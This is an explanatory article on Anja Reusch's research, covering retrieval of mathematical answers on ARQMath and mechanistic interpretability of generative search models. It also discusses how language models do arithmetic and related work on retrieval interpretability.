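# Anja Reusch on mechanistic interpretability of language and retrieval models

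## Career, early work on mathematical search, and the tools of interpretability

Anja Reusch is a computer scientist who works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Most research in the field has been on general language models. Reusch came to it from information retrieval, the science behind search engines, and much of her work concerns models that find documents, whose internals few others have studied. She has also worked on how language models do arithmetic and on a benchmark for interpretability methods, and she has argued that researchers should judge interpretability findings by what people can do with them. Nearly all of this is joint work.

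Reusch received her Diplom (a German degree that combines bachelor's and master's) from TU Dresden in 2019 and her doctorate there in May 2024. Her thesis is titled *Transformer-Encoders for Mathematical Answer Retrieval*, according to *Anja Reusch*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp. In August 2024 she joined Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion in Haifa as a postdoc, and a month later she won an Azrieli International Postdoctoral Fellowship. According to the Azrieli Foundation's *Anja Reusch* profile, her research aims to make search systems faster and more efficient. Her years in Dresden partly explain why this is an engineering goal rather than a safety one.

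### Searching for mathematics

The Dresden problem was how a program could find answers to new questions on Mathematics StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. A good answer may already be among the million or so older threads, but both questions and answers mix English with formulas.

Matching words works badly here. Suppose someone asks how to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. An old answer that solves t² − 5t + 6 = 0 is what they need, since the solutions are again 2 and 3, but it doesn't contain the letter x. Another old answer, which solves x² + 5x − 6 = 0, contains every symbol in the question, but the plus and minus are swapped and the solutions are 1 and −6. A program that counts shared symbols ranks this second answer higher, even though it doesn't help the asker.

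The ARQMath lab, a competition held in 2020, 2021 and 2022, tested systems on this problem. Its organisers supplied about 1 million questions and 1.4 million answers from 2010 to 2018, plus around a hundred newer questions per edition. For each new question, a team returned a ranked list of 1,000 old answers, and human assessors graded a pool of them from 0 to 3. The main score, nDCG′, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best answers are ranked near the top. A second score, p′@10, is the share of the first ten answers graded 2 or 3. Both scores ignore ungraded answers.

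Reusch worked on this with Maik Thiele and Wolfgang Lehner. They started from ALBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, with 12 million parameters. ALBERT's developers had trained it on books and Wikipedia, so its training data contained very little mathematical notation. The Dresden team therefore trained it further on StackExchange posts, to fill in missing words or symbols and to tell whether two neighbouring passages were in the right order. They then trained it for the search task itself. The model takes in a question and a candidate answer as one piece of text and outputs the probability that the answer fits, which serves as the ranking score. The team paired each question once with one of its real answers and once with an answer picked at random from another question on a related topic, which gave 1.9 million training pairs.

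*An ALBERT-based Similarity Measure for Mathematical Answer Retrieval* (Reusch, Thiele and Lehner, 2021) reported results on a par with the best systems of the time. A few months later, *TU_DBS in the ARQMath Lab 2021, CLEF* (Reusch, Thiele and Lehner, 2021) reported that the model did best on questions that depended on the written text, but that older systems without neural networks still did better on questions that depended on formulas.

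In their competition entry, they tried to fix this by changing the further training. In one variant they split the posts into sentences as usual, and in another they split them into separate chunks of text and formula. Separating text from formulas raised nDCG′ from 0.354 to 0.367 on formula questions and from 0.375 to 0.421 on text questions. On questions that needed both, the score fell from 0.365 to 0.321, which makes sense because the second model had never been trained on text and formulas in the same example. The best entry overall was a standard ALBERT with long further training on sentences.

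A year later Reusch, Thiele and Lehner (2022), in *Transformer-Encoder and Decoder Models for Questions on Math*, combined the two ways of cutting and added a third that split equations at signs such as "=". They also gave the model 501 new vocabulary items for LaTeX, the typesetting code in which mathematicians write formulas, so that the command for a fraction no longer fell into meaningless pieces. And they used up to ten right and ten wrong answers per question instead of one of each. The nDCG′ scores show the effect:

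| System | 2020 questions | 2021 questions | 2022 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' strongest baseline, 2021 | 0.279 | 0.203 | – |
| Dresden ALBERT, 2021 | 0.380 | 0.377 | – |
| Best rival team, 2021 | 0.433 | 0.434 | – |
| Dresden ALBERT, 2022 | 0.446 | 0.454 | 0.436 |

The 2021 entry had the highest p′@10 of any team on that year's questions, 0.227, but the organisers' baseline scored 0.282. A 2022 variant with extra training on graded answers had the best p′@10 of any fully automatic entry, 0.278, meaning that roughly one in four of its top ten answers was relevant.

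Two side experiments raise doubts about how much mathematics the models had learned. In 2021 the team also entered a contest for finding similar formulas. Their best run scored 0.426 on the 2020 questions, against 0.691 for the organisers' baseline, though hardware limits had restricted them to searching only part of the collection. In 2022 they trained GPT-2, an early text generator, to write answers instead of finding them. The best run averaged 0.325 on the scale from 0 to 3. When asked for a formula for sums of sums of triangular numbers, with a proof, GPT-2 returned a line that the asker had already written.

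The ALBERT ranker was also slow because it has to run once for every pair of question and answer. In 2021, a single question took between ten minutes and an hour on a data-centre graphics card. The team tried ColBERT, which processes questions and answers separately and so can prepare the answers in advance. It processed a hundred questions in about six minutes on two much weaker cards, but its best nDCG′ was 0.225. The ALBERT ranker's slowness may have prompted Reusch's interest in faster search.

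### What the models had learned

Improving a model's rankings reveals little about why it ranks as it does. The Dresden work includes two attempts to explain this, which were Reusch's first work on interpretability.

The earlier one is about structure. The parts of a formula are nested, which is hard to see when the formula is written from left to right. In m = r/v², the equals sign joins m to a fraction, the fraction joins r to a power, and the power joins v to 2. Mathematicians can draw this nesting as an operator tree, with the equals sign at the top. Distances in the tree differ from distances in the LaTeX code, where r and v are almost side by side. In the tree, v is three steps from r and two steps from its exponent.

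In *Extracting Operator Trees from Model Embeddings*, Reusch and Lehner (2022) tested whether a model's embeddings, the vectors it computes for each symbol, contain these distances. They used a probe, a small model trained on the vectors of a larger one, that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had designed for English grammar. It consists of a single matrix B. For two symbols with vectors uᵢ and uⱼ, the predicted distance is the length of B(uᵢ − uⱼ), and training adjusts B to bring the predictions as close as possible to the true number of steps in the tree. If B also does this well on new formulas, the vectors contain the tree in a form that a single linear transformation can recover.

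Reusch and Lehner trained the probe on 50,000 ARQMath formulas and tested it on another 10,000. They fitted it to each layer of 13 models, five times with different random starts. For ordinary BERT, the correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at 0.713, and the probe recovered 53% of the tree's edges. For a BERT with further training on ARQMath, the figures were 0.815 and 70%. The probe worked best on the middle layers, as Hewitt and Manning had found for English. None of the models had been trained on trees, only on filling gaps in strings of text and LaTeX.

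Ordinary BERT already reaches a correlation of 0.65 in the earliest layer measured, so a good part of the correlation doesn't require mathematical training, perhaps because symbols that are close in a formula are often close in its tree as well. The gain of about 0.1 from mathematical training is more informative than the absolute numbers. Reusch and Lehner also checked that this gain didn't come from overlap between the training posts and the test formulas. The ARQMath-trained models did just as well on formulas from a separate set of competition problems.

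The mathematically trained ALBERT had the second-lowest tree scores of all 13 models (0.680 and 51%), yet it was among the best at finding answers in the 2022 competition. It ranked ahead of a mathematically trained RoBERTa, another BERT variant, whose tree scores were clearly higher. If good search depended on the tree, RoBERTa should have ranked higher. Reusch and Lehner took this as a reason to doubt that the models rely on the tree at all when they search. They also stated that a probe can't settle the question, because it can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it.

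In *Investigating the Usage of Formulae in Mathematical Answer Retrieval*, Reusch, Gonsior, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) directly studied how one answer-ranking model uses formulas. They examined three things that might drive its scores: the presence of formulas, their structure, and the overlap of variable names between question and answer. The model relied mainly on shallow features such as the overlap. In the example of the quadratic equations, a model like this would probably make the same mistake as word matching and favour the answer containing x.

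They also found a shortcut in the training data, a cue that separates right answers from wrong ones without any mathematics. It hindered the use of structure, and overall accuracy improved when they removed it. Such a shortcut could easily arise under the 2021 recipe, because a real answer tends to reuse the asker's letters and a random answer from another thread often doesn't. Reusch and colleagues had already suspected something similar in 2022. Going from one wrong answer per question to ten had helped most on formula questions (0.403 to 0.444), and they guessed that some of the extra wrong answers used the same symbols as the question, so matching symbols was no longer enough. The later study covers one model and one task, so it doesn't show that every such ranker works this way. But it does change how to interpret the tree result, since a model can represent a formula's structure fairly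 well and still rank answers by which letters they contain.

The field has since moved to larger models and to dense embeddings, which turn the question and document into separate vectors and compare them. In *Formula-Text Cross-Retrieval*, Li (2025) found that a fine-tuned model of this type clearly beat both keyword search and off-the-shelf embeddings from OpenAI. But when *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) tested current embedding models on pairs of mathematically equivalent statements written in very different language, the models still tended to group statements by terminology. Reusch had returned to this problem in 2025 with Jonathan Drechsel and Steffen Herbold. They built a tool that rewrites formulas into equivalents that look different and non-equivalents that look alike, so that a model can train on cases where appearance is misleading.

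### Tools for looking inside a model

Reusch's later work mostly replaces probes with methods that change something inside the model and watch the result. The vocabulary is small.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. An encoder, such as ALBERT, takes in a whole text and outputs a vector for every token. A decoder, such as GPT-2, produces output one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Some models combine the two.

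Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the model Reusch analyzes in the lecture slides *Interpretability of Generative Information Retrieval*, this vector contains 1,024 numbers. Attention and feed-forward layers both write to it. Self-attention moves information between positions within one text, while cross-attention moves information from the encoder's text into the decoder. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each position separately. Each MLP neuron activates for some inputs and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it activates.

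Activation patching tests whether a component of a model matters for its answer. For example, a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher saves the output of one MLP from the Colosseum run, then runs the Eiffel Tower sentence again with the saved output in place of the original. If the answer changes to "Rome", that MLP carries information about which city the landmark is in. If the answer doesn't change, either the MLP doesn't carry that information or other components compensate for the replacement.

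Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model performs.

The logit lens reads a model's internal state without changing it. At its last step, a model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every item in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same multiplication to a vector from the middle of the network, or to what a single component adds. If the answer "Paris" ranks first halfway through the network, it is already present at that point. A low rank is weaker evidence that the answer is absent, because the information may be present in a form that the final matrix doesn't detect.

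A circuit is a subset of the model's parts that carries out most of a task. In the city example, it might be a few attention components and MLPs that still produce "Paris" after the researcher ablates everything else.

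## How a generative search model finds a document

Most neural search systems keep the documents outside the model. These include dense retrievers, which compare separate vectors for the query and the document, and cross-encoders such as the Dresden ALBERT, which process the two together. In generative retrieval, the model takes a query such as "who wrote harry potter" and directly outputs the identifier of a matching document, such as Doc1421. The model's weights must contain all the information about the collection that the search requires.

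This makes the collection hard to change. Removing a page from an ordinary index means deleting an entry, but nobody knows which weights of a generative model to alter. Reusch explains in her slides that she studies how these models work because she wants to add, delete and change documents without retraining. As far as Reusch and Belinkov know, their paper *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models* (2025) is the first mechanistic study of such models.

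### The models

Earlier groups hadn't released their trained models, so Reusch and Belinkov trained five of their own. They started from T5-large, a general-purpose encoder-decoder, and followed a 2022 method called DSI. In most training examples, the model gets the first 32 tokens of a document and has to output the document's identifier. In the rest, it gets a question that the document answers and has the same task. Three of the models use documents and questions from Natural Questions, in collections of increasing size (NQ10k, NQ100k and NQ320k). The other two use TriviaQA, and one of these learned from machine-generated queries instead of document text.

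Each document has its own token in the model's vocabulary. The decoder receives the same start token for every query, runs once, and produces one vector. The output matrix turns this vector into a score for each document, and sorting the documents by score gives the ranking. The decoder's residual stream is therefore a single vector, which makes it much easier to study than that of a model writing a sentence.

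The drawback is the size of the output matrix, which needs a row of 1,024 numbers for each document. For a million documents that is about a billion numbers, more than T5-large has in total. The largest collection in the study has about 220,000 documents. Other systems build identifiers from several tokens, and *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (2026) defines generative retrieval this way. Three tokens with 256 possible values each can identify 16.8 million documents.

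The NQ10k model ranks a correct document in its top ten for 63.9% of test queries and first for about 40%. The NQ320k model ranks one first for about 20%. Nearly all the experiments inside the decoder use only queries for which the model ranked a correct document first. This is common practice, but it means the findings describe how the model succeeds, which it does for fewer than half of the Natural Questions queries.

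### Swapping the encoder

The encoder might identify the document and pass the result to the decoder, or it might pass on only the query's meaning and leave the matching to the decoder. To find out which, Reusch and Belinkov trained four more models on NQ10k, each with a different set of ten documents left out. They then paired each new encoder with the full model's decoder and ran queries for the ten documents that encoder had not been trained on.

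These hybrids ranked 8, 7, 8 and 8 of the ten documents first, while the full model ranked all ten first. If the encoder identified documents, the hybrids should almost always have failed. Reusch and Belinkov then tried the original T5 encoder, which had no retrieval training. The right document still came first for most of the queries that the full model had answered correctly. The average rank worsened to 21.66, but much of that was due to a few documents that fell below rank 1,000.

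So a model can find a document even if its encoder has never processed it. Some information about the documents may still be in the encoder, however. Nine of the forty missing documents lost first place, so the trained encoder contributes something, perhaps only a better fit with its decoder. It could also contain a second copy of information in the decoder, which the swap wouldn't reveal. On their project page, Reusch and Belinkov conclude only that the documents are "not (exclusively)" stored in the encoder. The decoder in this experiment also includes the output matrix, which has a row for every document, and the swap can't separate the contribution of these rows from that of the layers.

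### Three stages in the decoder

The decoder has 24 layers, each with a self-attention, a cross-attention and an MLP component, for a total of 72 components. Reusch and Belinkov first measured the length of the vector each component adds to the residual stream, relative to the overall change in that layer. MLPs dominate in layers 0–6, cross-attention becomes more prominent in layers 7–17, and MLPs dominate again in layers 18–23. They call these three ranges of layers the priming, bridging and interaction stages.

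A component can add a long vector without affecting the answer, so the researchers next tested the components' effect by replacing their outputs. Replacing a single component in a single layer had no visible effect, possibly because the other layers compensated. They therefore replaced the outputs of all components of one type throughout a stage, using either zeros, each component's average output over the correctly answered queries, or the output of the same component in the original T5. The table gives the percentage of NQ10k queries for which the right document was no longer ranked first.

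| Component | Replacement | Priming (0–6) | Bridging (7–17) | Interaction (18–23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | zero | 92.86 | 7.83 | 96.72 |
| MLPs | average | 0.76 | 5.56 | 48.23 |
| MLPs | original T5 | 5.30 | 7.07 | 74.49 |
| Cross-attention | zero | 4.29 | 21.72 | 39.65 |
| Cross-attention | average | 4.55 | 20.45 | 42.93 |
| Cross-attention | original T5 | 7.58 | 17.93 | 34.09 |
| Self-attention | zero | 1.52 | 2.27 | 6.57 |
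| Self-attention | average | 0.00 | 2.02 | 6.06 |
| Self-attention | original T5 | 5.30 | 5.56 | 7.32 |

Replacing the output of the priming MLPs with zeros displaces the right document in 92.86% of queries, while replacing it with its average does so in only 0.76%. Together, the two tests show that the later layers depend on this output, but that it can be the same for every query. This makes sense because every run begins with the same start token, and the query can enter only through cross-attention, which does little in the first seven layers.

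The contrast is weaker in the other models. On NQ320k the two figures are 34.40% and 3.39%, and on TriviaQA they are 29.89% and 14.70%. In the models trained on larger collections, the MLPs of the first two stages seem about equally important. Reusch and Belinkov suspect that priming lasts longer than seven layers in these models. The stage boundaries are therefore approximate.

For cross-attention, by contrast, replacing the output with its average in either the bridging or the interaction stage hurts retrieval about as much as replacing it with zeros, so the important part of the output is the part that varies with the query. With either replacement, the model still finds the right document for more than half of the NQ10k queries, probably because cross-attention in the other stage still brings in the query.

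The MLPs in the interaction stage matter most, and retrieval training changed them most. Replacing their outputs with the original T5's displaces the right document in 74.49% of queries on NQ10k and 92.69% on NQ320k. The MLPs in the priming stage hardly changed. T5 seems to have already had a mechanism for moving information from the encoder to the decoder, and retrieval training mainly added the documents at the end of it.

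Reusch and Belinkov conclude that query and document information interact only in this last stage. When the stage's MLPs are fixed at their average output, which is the same for every query, the model still ranks the right document first out of 10,000 in 48.23% of cases. This suggests that some of the matching happens outside these MLPs, perhaps in the output matrix.

### How much of the decoder is enough

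To test whether the important components are enough together, Reusch and Belinkov removed self-attention from every layer and cross-attention from layers 0–6, and replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 0–17 with their averages. Of the original 72 components, 23 still respond to the query: 11 cross-attention components in the bridging stage, and 6 cross-attention components and 6 MLPs in the interaction stage. The averaged MLPs still contribute fixed vectors, and the NQ10k model would mostly fail without them.

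On the test queries, the reduced NQ10k model keeps 94% of the full model's top-rank accuracy. NQ320k and the standard TriviaQA model keep 82%, and NQ100k and the other TriviaQA model keep 78%. The 23 components are a circuit in the sense introduced above, but a coarse one, because each MLP contains thousands of neurons and the experiment doesn't show which matter.

The paper suggests two practical uses. Training could adjust only the components that need to change, and inference could skip self-attention and reuse the fixed vectors. The paper doesn't measure the savings from either. The reduced model lost more than a fifth of its accuracy on NQ100k and was never retrained, so it's unclear whether that loss could be recovered.

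The model can do without self-attention largely because its identifiers are single tokens, so the decoder has no other positions to bring information from. In her slides, Reusch describes a follow-up on identifiers with several tokens, where this changes. Suppose the model has output 1, 5 and 2 for a query about wizard books and would output 8 next. One experiment replaces the self-attention output at this step with that from a run with the same query but different earlier tokens. Another uses the output from a run with the same earlier tokens but a query about science fiction. The results indicate that self-attention carries information about both the earlier tokens and the query, and how much the model relies on each seems to depend on the dataset and the type of identifier. Cross-attention and MLPs play similar roles to those in the single-token models.

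### What cross-attention passes on

To find out what cross-attention contributes to the MLPs, Reusch and Belinkov first tested which components produce the final ranking. They ran the NQ10k model normally but computed the scores from the MLP outputs alone. The right document stayed first for 67% of queries and in the top ten for the rest. With only the cross-attention outputs, it always ranked below 100th. Cross-attention must therefore affect the ranking mostly through the MLPs.

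To trace this, they used the fact that the residual stream r is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, r = c₁ + c₂ + …. A neuron with input weights w activates when w · r is positive. Since w · r = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + …, each term measures how much one component contributed to activating the neuron. They did the same for cross-attention, splitting the score that determines which query token it attends to most.

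The neurons in the interaction stage get most of their activation from cross-attention. Cross-attention gets most of its score from the priming MLPs, which is why Reusch and Belinkov use the term "priming". These findings come from splitting up one normal run, without intervening on the connection between two components, so they are weaker evidence than the patching results.

The logit lens then shows which tokens are closest to the cross-attention outputs. For the query "who won the football championship in 2002", the tokens closest to the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units in a cross-attention component) are "football", "Football", "fotbal", "soccer" and "NFL". For another head, they are variants of "year", including the German "jahr". Reusch and Belinkov compare this to query expansion, an old search technique that adds related words to a query. The related words aren't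 always helpful. For a question about a sequel to the film "Baytown Outlaws", one head's top tokens are "town", "towns", "city", "Town" and "village".

In the bridging stage of NQ10k, document identifiers make up only 0.1% of the 100 highest-scoring tokens and 2.3% of the top 1,000, although they are roughly a quarter of the vocabulary. Their low ranks in the logit lens don't prove on their own that cross-attention passes on no identifiers, but the encoder swap supports that conclusion too, because the original T5 encoder never learned the identifiers and so can't have passed them on.

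Reusch and Belinkov studied only T5-large. Much of the mechanism seems to come from T5's pre-training, so they expect that models with different pre-training may work differently.

### Editing the collection

*Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three-stage account to the problem that motivated the original research, which is how to add new documents to a trained model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first examined what goes wrong when document identifiers have several tokens. The encoder placed the new documents close to related old ones, but the model found only 17.3% of the new documents in its top ten, compared with 86.2% of the old ones. It still got about 40% of the individual identifier tokens right. They concluded that the encoder handles new documents well enough and that the problem is the decoder's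 mapping to identifiers.

Their method, DOME, uses average patching to choose which decoder MLPs to edit. It then adds an update Δ to the output weights W of these MLPs, chosen to minimize

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

K₁ contains the neuron activations for queries about new documents, and V₁ contains the MLP outputs that would lead to the right identifiers. K₀ contains activations for old queries. The first term makes the new documents findable, and the second preserves the outputs for old queries. Many queries share the same next identifier token, which causes difficulty because their target outputs become nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin with targets that keep some of the model's original predictions for each query, and gradually shift to the exact token. DOME improved retrieval of new documents and took about 60% of the time of ordinary further training. The update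 still takes considerable time, but it is close to what Reusch set out to achieve, and it is the sort of practical use by which she and her co-authors want to judge interpretability.

*A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval* (Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke, 2026) found that a model trained further on new documents became substantially worse at finding old ones. The decline was modest when the researchers left the weights unchanged and only added the new identifiers to the allowed outputs, so most of the forgetting comes from changing the weights. They added a separate memory to the decoder and, after each round of training, updated only a small number of its entries, favouring those that earlier documents rarely used. This reduces forgetting without the need to locate the old documents in the decoder.

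### Interpretability of other search models

Researchers have also applied patching to search models that store documents externally. In *MechIR*, Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) released a toolkit for this and tried it on two architectures by adding query words to documents. In a cross-encoder, several attention heads consistently responded to the added words. In a bi-encoder, a type of dense retriever, the response was spread over many heads, which is unsurprising because no part of a bi-encoder can compare the document with the query.

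In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) cite the GenIR study and examine gender bias. They gave five bi-encoders male, female and neutral versions of otherwise identical documents. Using path patching, which replaces the signal along one route between two components, they found that the difference in scores originates in the input embeddings and that, in most of the models, a few attention heads in the last layers carry it to the final vector. Path patching would be a natural way to test the connections that Reusch and Belinkov inferred from sums.

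Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reduced the score differences, but not some of the largest ones. In those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". These heads also match words between query and document, so removing the bias this way could make search worse. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a gender direction to the model's internal vectors. Adding it at the embeddings shrank the differences whether they steered towards male or female. Adding it at the late heads shifted the scores towards male or female documents as intended. They tested this on only 100 documents and don't know whether it also disturbs word matching.

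Another approach is to explain the finished embedding rather than how the network computes it. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector down into a few active features from a large dictionary. A language model then describes each feature in words. They also train small networks to estimate, from a document's embedding, the embedding of its summary, its purpose or a set of questions and answers about it, because these make some of the content easier to detect. For a question about Marx's account of profit, a plain autoencoder explains the match with features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while Xetrieval finds the much more informative "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

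But that feature is active only in the transformed versions of the document's embedding, not in the original, so an explanation based on it could describe something the search model never used. Cai and colleagues checked this by removing the directions of the shared features from the original embedding. Similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, on average by more than with the plain autoencoder. This shows that the features as a group affect the score, but not that each description is right.

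*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) builds embeddings that people can read as answers to yes-or-no questions, so the features don't have to be described afterwards. In its example from a search dataset, two texts both have a "yes" for questions about education and medical care but differ on questions about specific numerical thresholds. A user can see from the answers which topics two texts share, but not how the network arrived at those answers.

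## How language models do arithmetic, and a benchmark for finding circuits

The search study stopped at whole components, but Reusch and her co-authors analysed arithmetic down to single neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) examined how a language model correctly completes "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the model has learned many simple rules about numbers and adds up their effects to produce the answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics". On their account, the model neither follows a general procedure, like the column subtraction that children learn at school, nor recalls answers memorised from its training data.

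They studied the models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had special training in arithmetic. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B. The numbers in the problems ran from 0 to 300, and every answer had to fit in a single token, which for Llama3-8B ruled out answers above about 1,000.

### From 226 − 68 to 158

For Llama3-8B, the problem is four tokens long. The first MLP adds information about each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the "=". From layer 16 on, the MLPs at that position produce the answer. A probe can't read the answer accurately from any earlier layer or any other position.

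One neuron in layer 24 activates for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens in that range. Another favours results that end in 8. These two leave 158, 168 and 178, so other neurons have to distinguish between them. Some neurons respond to only one operand. One activates when the second operand is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. Neurons like this often supply information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers. Each neuron's contribution is small, and the model outputs 158 because that token ends up with the highest total.

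### The evidence for the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues located the arithmetic circuit with activation patching and then measured its faithfulness:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. M is the full model, c is the circuit with all other components fixed at their average outputs, and ∅ is the model with every component fixed this way. At a score of 0, the circuit does no better than ∅, and at 1 it favours the right answer as strongly as the full model.

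The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. The circuit includes every MLP, so the score mainly shows that the model needs few attention heads (six for addition, subtraction and division, and twenty for multiplication). A circuit can also score close to 1 and still answer wrongly if a neighbouring number has a slightly higher logit.

When the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, faithfulness stayed high. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. They then checked each neuron against a list of rules, which could concern a range of values, a remainder (the result is a multiple of 8), a pattern of digits (the tens digit is 5) or two identical numbers. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated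 the neuron most. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule.

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, the researchers knocked out one heuristic at a time by setting all its neurons to zero. The table gives the average accuracy afterwards on problems the heuristic covers and on problems it doesn't. Accuracy was about 0.95 before the knockouts.

| Operation | Related problems | Unrelated problems |
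|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Subtraction | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Multiplication | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Division | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Removing a heuristic's neurons lowers accuracy mainly on the problems related to that heuristic, although for multiplication the difference between related and unrelated problems is small. Accuracy on related problems doesn't fall to zero because several other heuristics still contribute to the right answer. In a second experiment, the researchers took one problem at a time and removed neurons from all the heuristics that cover it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics.

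To find out why the model gets some problems wrong, the researchers compared 50 problems that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of rules isn't the reason. But these neurons raised the logit of the right answer slightly less in total. Some fail to activate when they should, and others favour the right answer too weakly. This explanation is tentative because the difference was small and the sample was only 100 problems.

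They also looked at when the heuristics develop, using saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, those that remained at the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Knocking out 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that the model first used some other method. However, the finished Pythia gets only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right, against 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B, so the heuristics could develop differently in a model that is good at arithmetic.

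### Heuristics or rotation?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave what looks like a competing account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and found that a model's vector for a number a is close to a linear combination of these terms:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. The circle for T = 2 separates odd from even. Adding the straight-line term a turns the circles into a kind of helix.

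A model could add such numbers by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. For 27 + 35, it would start at 7 on the circle of ten, move 5 steps and arrive at 2, the last digit of the sum. On the circle of a hundred, it would arrive at 62. The numbers 61 and 63 are so close to 62 on that circle that a small error could give the wrong answer, and the smaller circles help to tell the three apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. Putting a number's real vector into a run on a different sum raised the logit of the matching answer by 8.34, and putting in the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21. In GPT-J, they found that the MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum and that later MLPs turn it into the answer token. They couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, but suspect the MLPs use a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin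 a sin b. They accept that rotation may be one of several methods. The helix of the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of the neurons. A neuron that activates for results ending in 8 is active at one point on the circle of ten, and one that activates for a range of values is active along an arc of a larger circle. The important GPT-J neurons respond periodically, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe which numbers activate each neuron. The helix is a less complete description outside addition and subtraction. For integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, a generic statistical summary of the vectors worked better than the helix.

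The two explanations differ on whether the model has an algorithm. Rotation would work for any two numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics works only where enough rules favour the right answer strongly enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that would settle the question.

Newer evidence suggests that addition is more orderly than the word "bag" implies. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18. They form separate groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a single period. The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the internal state from "6 + 8 =" into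 a question about months, the model answered February. Such transfers worked about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary questions about months.

This partly supports the rotation account for addition. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the circles tenfold to change the model's answer through them alone, so other signals probably contribute too. They also found errors that arise after the addition. When the model wrongly answered questions such as which month is twenty months after October, it had still computed the right sum (here 30) in 63% of the tests.

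### How far the findings extend

Nikankin and colleagues used only problems written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems written in symbols, in words and in Python code. Accuracy depended on the format. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the multiplications in code but only 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them destroyed it.

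They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because of how the shared neurons activate, not because it uses a different circuit. But the model has already computed the answer in the successful run, so the copied activations may simply contain it. The experiment shows that the formats share the last part of the computation, but not what went wrong earlier.

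What the neurons do varies more between formats than which neurons are used. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. Requiring an exact match is strict, since one neuron can have several types. Between any two formats, the sets overlapped by about 75%. The result still suggests that the labels describe a neuron's behaviour on one kind of input and don't fully define what it does.

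The labels also depend on the judgement of Nikankin and colleagues, who chose them by looking at activation patterns and acknowledge that the model may use abstractions humans wouldn't recognise. With so many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns, some neurons could match a rule by coincidence. The knockouts are therefore stronger evidence than the 91% figure.

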